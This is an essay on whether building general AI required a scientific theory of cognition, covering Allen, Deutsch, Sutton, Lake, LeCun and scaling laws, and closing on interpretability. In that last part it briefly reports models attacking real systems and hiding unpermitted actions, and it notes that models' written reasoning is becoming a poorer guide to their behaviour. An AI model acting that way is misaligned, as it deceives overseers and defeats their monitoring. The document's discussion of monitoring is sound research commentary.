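Ray Kurzweil forecast that machines would surpass all human abilities by about 2045. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had funded a large brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that faster computers would not be enough: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more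 specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three would take until after 2045. He thought copying would fail because even a perfect scan does not show how the scanned parts behave.

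The essayist Lincoln Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. He is right that a simulation needs no theory of how neurons together produce thought, but it does need an accurate account of single neurons, and even that is hard to get. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and when Allen and Greaves wrote 25 years later, nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from it.

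AI Impacts found Allen's case for slow progress too thin to judge, because he offered no measurements of how fast brain science or AI was progressing or how far either had to go. One of his examples now gives a rough measure of AI's progress. He thought AI was a long way from inferring that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion of his essay, a commenter guessed that once a program could do this, strong AI would probably not be far off. Any current chatbot can make this inference, and it learned to do so from text, without using brain scans.

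### Philosophy, or a century of discoveries

The physicist David Deutsch thought that Allen's kind of research was irrelevant to AGI. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he called AGI a matter of philosophy, "not computer science or neurophysiology". He was sure that AGI was possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. But he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years, because its researchers misunderstood what knowledge is.

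Deutsch thought that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, never by extracting ideas from experience. He therefore considered trying to build a machine that turns rewards and punishments into ideas as hopeless as trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. He also thought the recipe for creating explanations might be short, and that a single very good idea might be enough. He reasoned that because people can create explanations and apes can't, the recipe must lie in the fairly small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA.

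In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Rodney Brooks, who had built robots for decades, expected human-level AI to need a hundred years or more of discoveries, many of them in areas that few people were working on. He compared it to gravitational waves, which were detected 99 years after Einstein predicted them, even though much of the necessary technology had been in commercial use for half that time.

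His main worry about symbolic AI was that its symbols had no connection to the world. Suppose someone who knows no Korean has only a dictionary that defines Korean words in Korean. That person might work out some of the words by guessing which human activities they refer to. An alien that had never heard of Earth could not do even that, and neither could a program that only manipulates symbols.

Language models also began in that position. They would probably have stayed there with only a single dictionary, but they were trained on trillions of words of people describing things, arguing and giving instructions. That was enough for them to translate Korean, explain a Korean joke and follow Korean directions through a web page. Philosophers can still dispute whether the words mean anything to the model, but the thought experiment was a poor prediction of what a program could do with symbols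 alone.

### Yudkowsky on hoping without understanding

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that rival schools of AI kept proposing ways to build intelligence, such as adding more knowledge, copying the brain's style of computing, or relying on evolution, without knowing how intelligence works. Advocates of neural networks had criticized symbolic researchers for years, but never for failing to understand intelligence, because they didn't understand it either.

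Yudkowsky granted that one such method, simulated evolution, would succeed eventually, perhaps on a computer the size of the Moon. But he argued that people who can't explain, step by step, how their design would produce intelligence have no right to expect that it will. Alchemists couldn't explain how their methods would work either, and few of them recognized that their main problem was that nobody had discovered chemistry.

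Readers raised two good objections. One was that some systems may be a mass of details, with no compact insight to find. The other was that Yudkowsky's argument also seems to require solving consciousness first, since every intelligent being we know of is conscious. He needs to explain why we would have to understand cognition first but not consciousness.

There is also a source of justified hope that he left out. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the prediction error of language models falls in a regular way as the computing used to train them grows:

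error ∝ (computing)<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times the computing multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, which is a drop of 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, which gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a larger model would predict text better, although nobody could say how the model did it. The alchemists had no comparable pattern to guide them. But the curve didn't show which abilities would come with the lower error, so Yudkowsky's criticism still applied to anyone who was confident in 2020 that the curve led to general intelligence.

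### What Lake and colleagues thought was missing

The most detailed list of missing mechanisms came from four researchers in cognitive science and AI. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, compared the neural networks of the time with what psychologists knew about children:

- **Intuitive physics.** Infants already expect objects to be solid and to go on existing when out of sight.
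- **Intuitive psychology.** A child who watches an expert play a video game assumes that the character on the screen is seeking some things and avoiding others, and so learns which objects are good before touching the controls.
- **Causal models.** People try to explain what they see, which lets them imagine what would have happened otherwise.
- **Compositionality.** People build new ideas by recombining parts of old ones.
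- **Learning to learn.** Experience with one task makes the next one quicker to pick up.

They contrasted the view that intelligence is finding patterns that predict the right answer with the view that it is building a model of the world and using it to explain and plan. They believed that human thought fundamentally relies on such models and that the networks of 2016 mostly found patterns.

Lake and colleagues claimed that studying people would continue to help AI, particularly with things people do well, which is a version of the speed thesis. People often cite their work in support of the necessity thesis, but Lake and colleagues did not defend it. They called AI that ignores human cognition "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach" and wrote that their article had little bearing on that approach.

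### Evolution and the genome

The simplest reply to the third premise is that evolution produced human minds without any understanding of cognition, so understanding isn't necessary in principle. This is much weaker as practical advice, because repeating evolution's search would take so much computing. But gradient descent also improves a network without anyone knowing what the weights should be, and it takes far less computing.

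Kurzweil replied within days that Allen and Greaves had overestimated how much there was to understand. He estimated that the human genome, after compression, holds about 50 million bytes, and that roughly half of that concerns the brain. Since 25 million bytes can't specify each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in an adult brain, the genes must describe a limited number of patterns that repeat many times and then learn from experience.

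The estimate is a fair reason to doubt that the brain's design is endlessly complicated, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to find. A program for training a language model can fit in a few hundred lines, yet researchers took about sixty years to arrive at them. Genes also work inside a living cell, whose chemistry supplies much that they don't specify. Kurzweil himself expected engineers to learn the principles of intelligence by studying the brain, and he disagreed with Allen mainly about how long that would take.

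### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reward learning, made a more radical reply in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He saw a pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers put their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains later run out. Then a rival wins with a general method that can use much more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

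Sutton gave four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that used human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with self-play added. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced programs designed to look for edges and simple shapes. He concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

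Cyc fits this pattern very well. But Sutton's four examples are selective. They all come from fields with exact rules or a lot of data, and he did not discuss robotics, where neither is easy to get.

Sutton warned against building in simple ideas about space, objects and other agents. These are much the same as the intuitive physics and psychology that Lake and colleagues wanted a learner to have early. But Lake's group accepted that this knowledge could be either inborn or learned from experience, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The remaining dispute is whether a system that starts with almost nothing can acquire this knowledge with reasonable resources.

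Sutton's argument still leaves room for new ideas. People had to invent search, backpropagation and the transformer, and the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with computing power, which is the property he recommends looking for. He argues against building the *contents* of minds into a machine, but leaves open where ideas about learning should come from. Many of them came from the study of animals and people.

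### What AI took from psychology and neuroscience

Sutton's own field is the best example. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant an electric shock was coming. He then gave them the noise and a light together, followed by the shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, although it had appeared before the shock every time. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule that, in simplified form, is:

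change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the animal expected)

If a shock counts as 1, a rat with an expectation of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1 raises its expectation by 0.08 after a shock. If the noise has already raised the expectation to 1, the difference between the shock and the expectation is zero, and the rat does not learn to associate the light with the shock. On this account, repetition alone does not produce learning, because animals learn only when an outcome surprises them.

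Sutton had studied psychology before computer science. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto extended the rule to predictions that change from moment to moment, producing the kind of formula that TD-Gammon used to learn backgammon. Their work later influenced the study of the brain. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that certain dopamine cells in monkeys respond much as the formula predicts, firing more when a reward is better than expected.

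Neural networks have similar origins. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a network of neurons in 1943. Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, was a psychologist, and so was David Rumelhart, one of the three people who popularized backpropagation in 1986. The layout of the networks that came to dominate computer vision came from studies of the visual cortex of cats. Lake and colleagues add that Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that building a child-like machine and educating it with rewards and punishments would be easier than programming an adult mind.

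Research on minds is, in this report's sense, an ancestor of today's general models. Engineers borrowed from psychology, but they took only a few simple ideas, most of them more than forty years old. Brooks criticized artificial neurons for reflecting roughly what people knew about the brain in 1948. But if such a crude approximation was enough to produce GPT-3, that suggests engineers did not need a deep understanding of the brain.

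Lake and colleagues quote a well-known textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. The remark is half right, since Wilbur Wright got some of his ideas about balance from watching how birds twist their wings. But he and his brother needed measurements of lift, not knowledge of how feathers grow. The corresponding knowledge in AI is mostly about learning in general, such as how error falls as computing power increases, and researchers got it from experiments on networks rather than on people.

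### Did general models need a theory of cognition?

The necessity thesis is false for the abilities that general models now have. These models write software, hold conversations and prove theorems, yet their builders had no theory of how people do any of these things. The complexity brake did not stop the builders because they did not try to understand human cognition first.

That still leaves open which premise was wrong. General intelligence may not need the mechanisms on lists like Lake's, or it may need them and training produced some of them. An experiment from 2022 supports the second possibility. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only written sequences of moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. They could then work out from the network's internal activity which squares held which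 colour of piece. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position.

The network was trained only to predict, but it developed a usable model of the board. So Lake and colleagues' distinction between prediction and model-building is less sharp than it looked, at least in a small world with exact rules.

Deutsch's view is harder to test. Companies use reward learning, which he thought hopeless, to train models to reason. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge worked with one of those models, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and most people would count the proof as a new explanation. A defender of Deutsch could answer that a mathematician took part and that mathematicians had chosen the problem long before. The agents that tried to reproduce two unpublished papers in 2026 were indeed poor at deciding which of their own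 ideas deserved more work, partly because they lacked criticism in Popper's sense. But engineers with no particular interest in Popper built AlphaEvolve, whose loop does consist of guesses and tests.

### What critics said was missing in 2025 and 2026

Research on cognition might still have to come first for the abilities that machines lack. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, AMI, with $1.03 billion of investment. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun told an audience in Paris that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

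LeCun often makes his case with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each:

30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun infers that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

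The arithmetic is right, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, while a page of text can hold the results of a century of research. Children born blind miss almost all of those 115 terabytes and still grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun could answer that they learn about the same physical world through touch and hearing. That is a better argument, but it concerns the kind of data rather than the quantity. Many current models also train on images and sound, so a limit on text alone would not apply to them.

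LeCun's evidence from robotics is stronger. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that nobody had built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and LeCun thinks machines lack this background. Google DeepMind's robot arm showed that learning from the web helps robots with unfamiliar objects, though the arm failed more than a third of the time.

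The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* adds to LeCun's list a persistent memory that lets a system learn from what happens to it. Sutton made a similar complaint in an interview in September 2025. He said that language models do not learn on the job, and that they imitate what people write without a goal in the world against which to check whether they were right. In his view they only partly follow his Bitter Lesson, since they use vast amounts of computing but depend on human knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said two months later that models generalise much worse than people. He described a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first.

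Chollet complained that models had skills but little ability to work out anything new. In 2025 he argued that they would need to combine neural networks with a search through possible programs, and he started a company to build such a system.

Some of these gaps have narrowed a great deal:

| Missing ability | Critic | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working out unfamiliar puzzles and games | Chollet | Mostly closed on his own ARC tests |
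| Long chains of correct reasoning | LeCun | Closed for much of mathematics and programming |
| Lasting learning from experience | LeCun, Sutton | Partly open; agents can save notes and reread them, which is not the same as acquiring a skill |
| Understanding the physical world | LeCun | Open |
| Choosing worthwhile goals in open-ended research | Sutton, in part | Open in the tests of mid-2026 |

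The second row needs some explanation. For several years LeCun had argued that a model that writes one token at a time must go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance *e* of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is:

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *e* at 0.1% and 5,000 tokens, the formula gives a less than 1% chance of a correct answer. But models now reason at much greater length and reach correct results. The formula assumes that no mistake can be undone, so it doesn't apply to a model that notices an error and goes back. Companies got this behaviour largely by rewarding right answers, without first finding out how people catch their own mistakes. LeCun now says that language models do well at code and mathematics, and that the difficulty lies in the physical world, where events are much harder to predict than the next word.

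Another reported gap is creativity. IT之家 cites a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who thinks language models can't make the creative leaps of a human genius and should run simulations of the physical world to build intuition before they write equations. His view is hard to defend for mathematics after the mathematical results of 2026, but it may be truer of physics, where the great leaps began with questions about what the world would look like from an unusual position.

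None of these critics proposes to wait for a theory of the mind. LeCun wants to train a "world model", a system that predicts what will follow from an action. If someone pushes a glass off a table, the model should predict that the glass will fall and break, but not where each splinter will land. This is another learning method, with different data and a different target. Sutton wants more learning from reward, and Chollet wants learning combined with search. LeCun takes some inspiration from how children learn, which supports the speed thesis a little. But if any of these critics is right, what AI still lacks will probably come from building and testing systems.

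### What AI researchers expected from scaling

Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report it published that March. 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The result is weaker support for the necessity thesis than it may seem. A researcher could think scaling insufficient and still expect the remaining ideas to come from ordinary engineering. What counts as a "current approach" also changes over time. Companies had only just begun to train models to reason at length, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that was a new idea or an extension of existing methods. The respondents also answered before nearly all of the results in the table above,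 so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### Can people trust what they do not understand?

The trust thesis has held up best of the three. Models are grown rather than built, as Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* puts it, and people know that they work but not really how. The same was once true of steam engines, which pumped water out of mines for a century before thermodynamics explained them.

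People often rely on things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because they had seen its effects in many patients. Relying on past experience works when future cases resemble past ones, but it is less reliable for an AI agent that constantly meets new situations. Unlike a drug, an agent might also try to look more effective than it is.

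Interpretability research tries to explain models from the inside. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes its recent history. Researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as cats, and mostly did not find them. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. In an artificially simple network with 512 neurons, for example, one combination seemed to represent God. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 "chair", so a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

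By 2024 and 2025 the findings had become much less clear. Different teams that mapped the same model got different maps. The combination for "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually worked just as well.

The two best-known teams then changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team later changed course too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by splitting the model into parts and describing how they interact. A complete account had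 proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One promising method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Lindsey's reasons for the change are evidence for the trust thesis. Until recently, people could learn a lot about a model by reading its written reasoning. But Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a poorer guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators need to know what was happening inside the model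 at the time.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, is more optimistic about a full explanation. He thinks the field misread its early evidence and that large models are tidier than small ones. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a separate pole.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this important work but warns against the excitement around it, partly because the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier studies. Knowing what each neuron responds to would also be only a start, because it would not explain how the neurons work together.

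The trust thesis calls for different research from the kind Allen had in mind. A better theory of human thought might suggest what to look for in a language model, but the model need not solve problems the way a person does, so researchers have to examine the model itself. Josh Batson of Anthropic describes this work as closer to biology than to mathematics or physics, according to Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*. Just as biologists need an organism to study, these researchers need a model, so much of the understanding that would make these systems trustworthy can come only after someone has built them, though it could come before companies deploy them.
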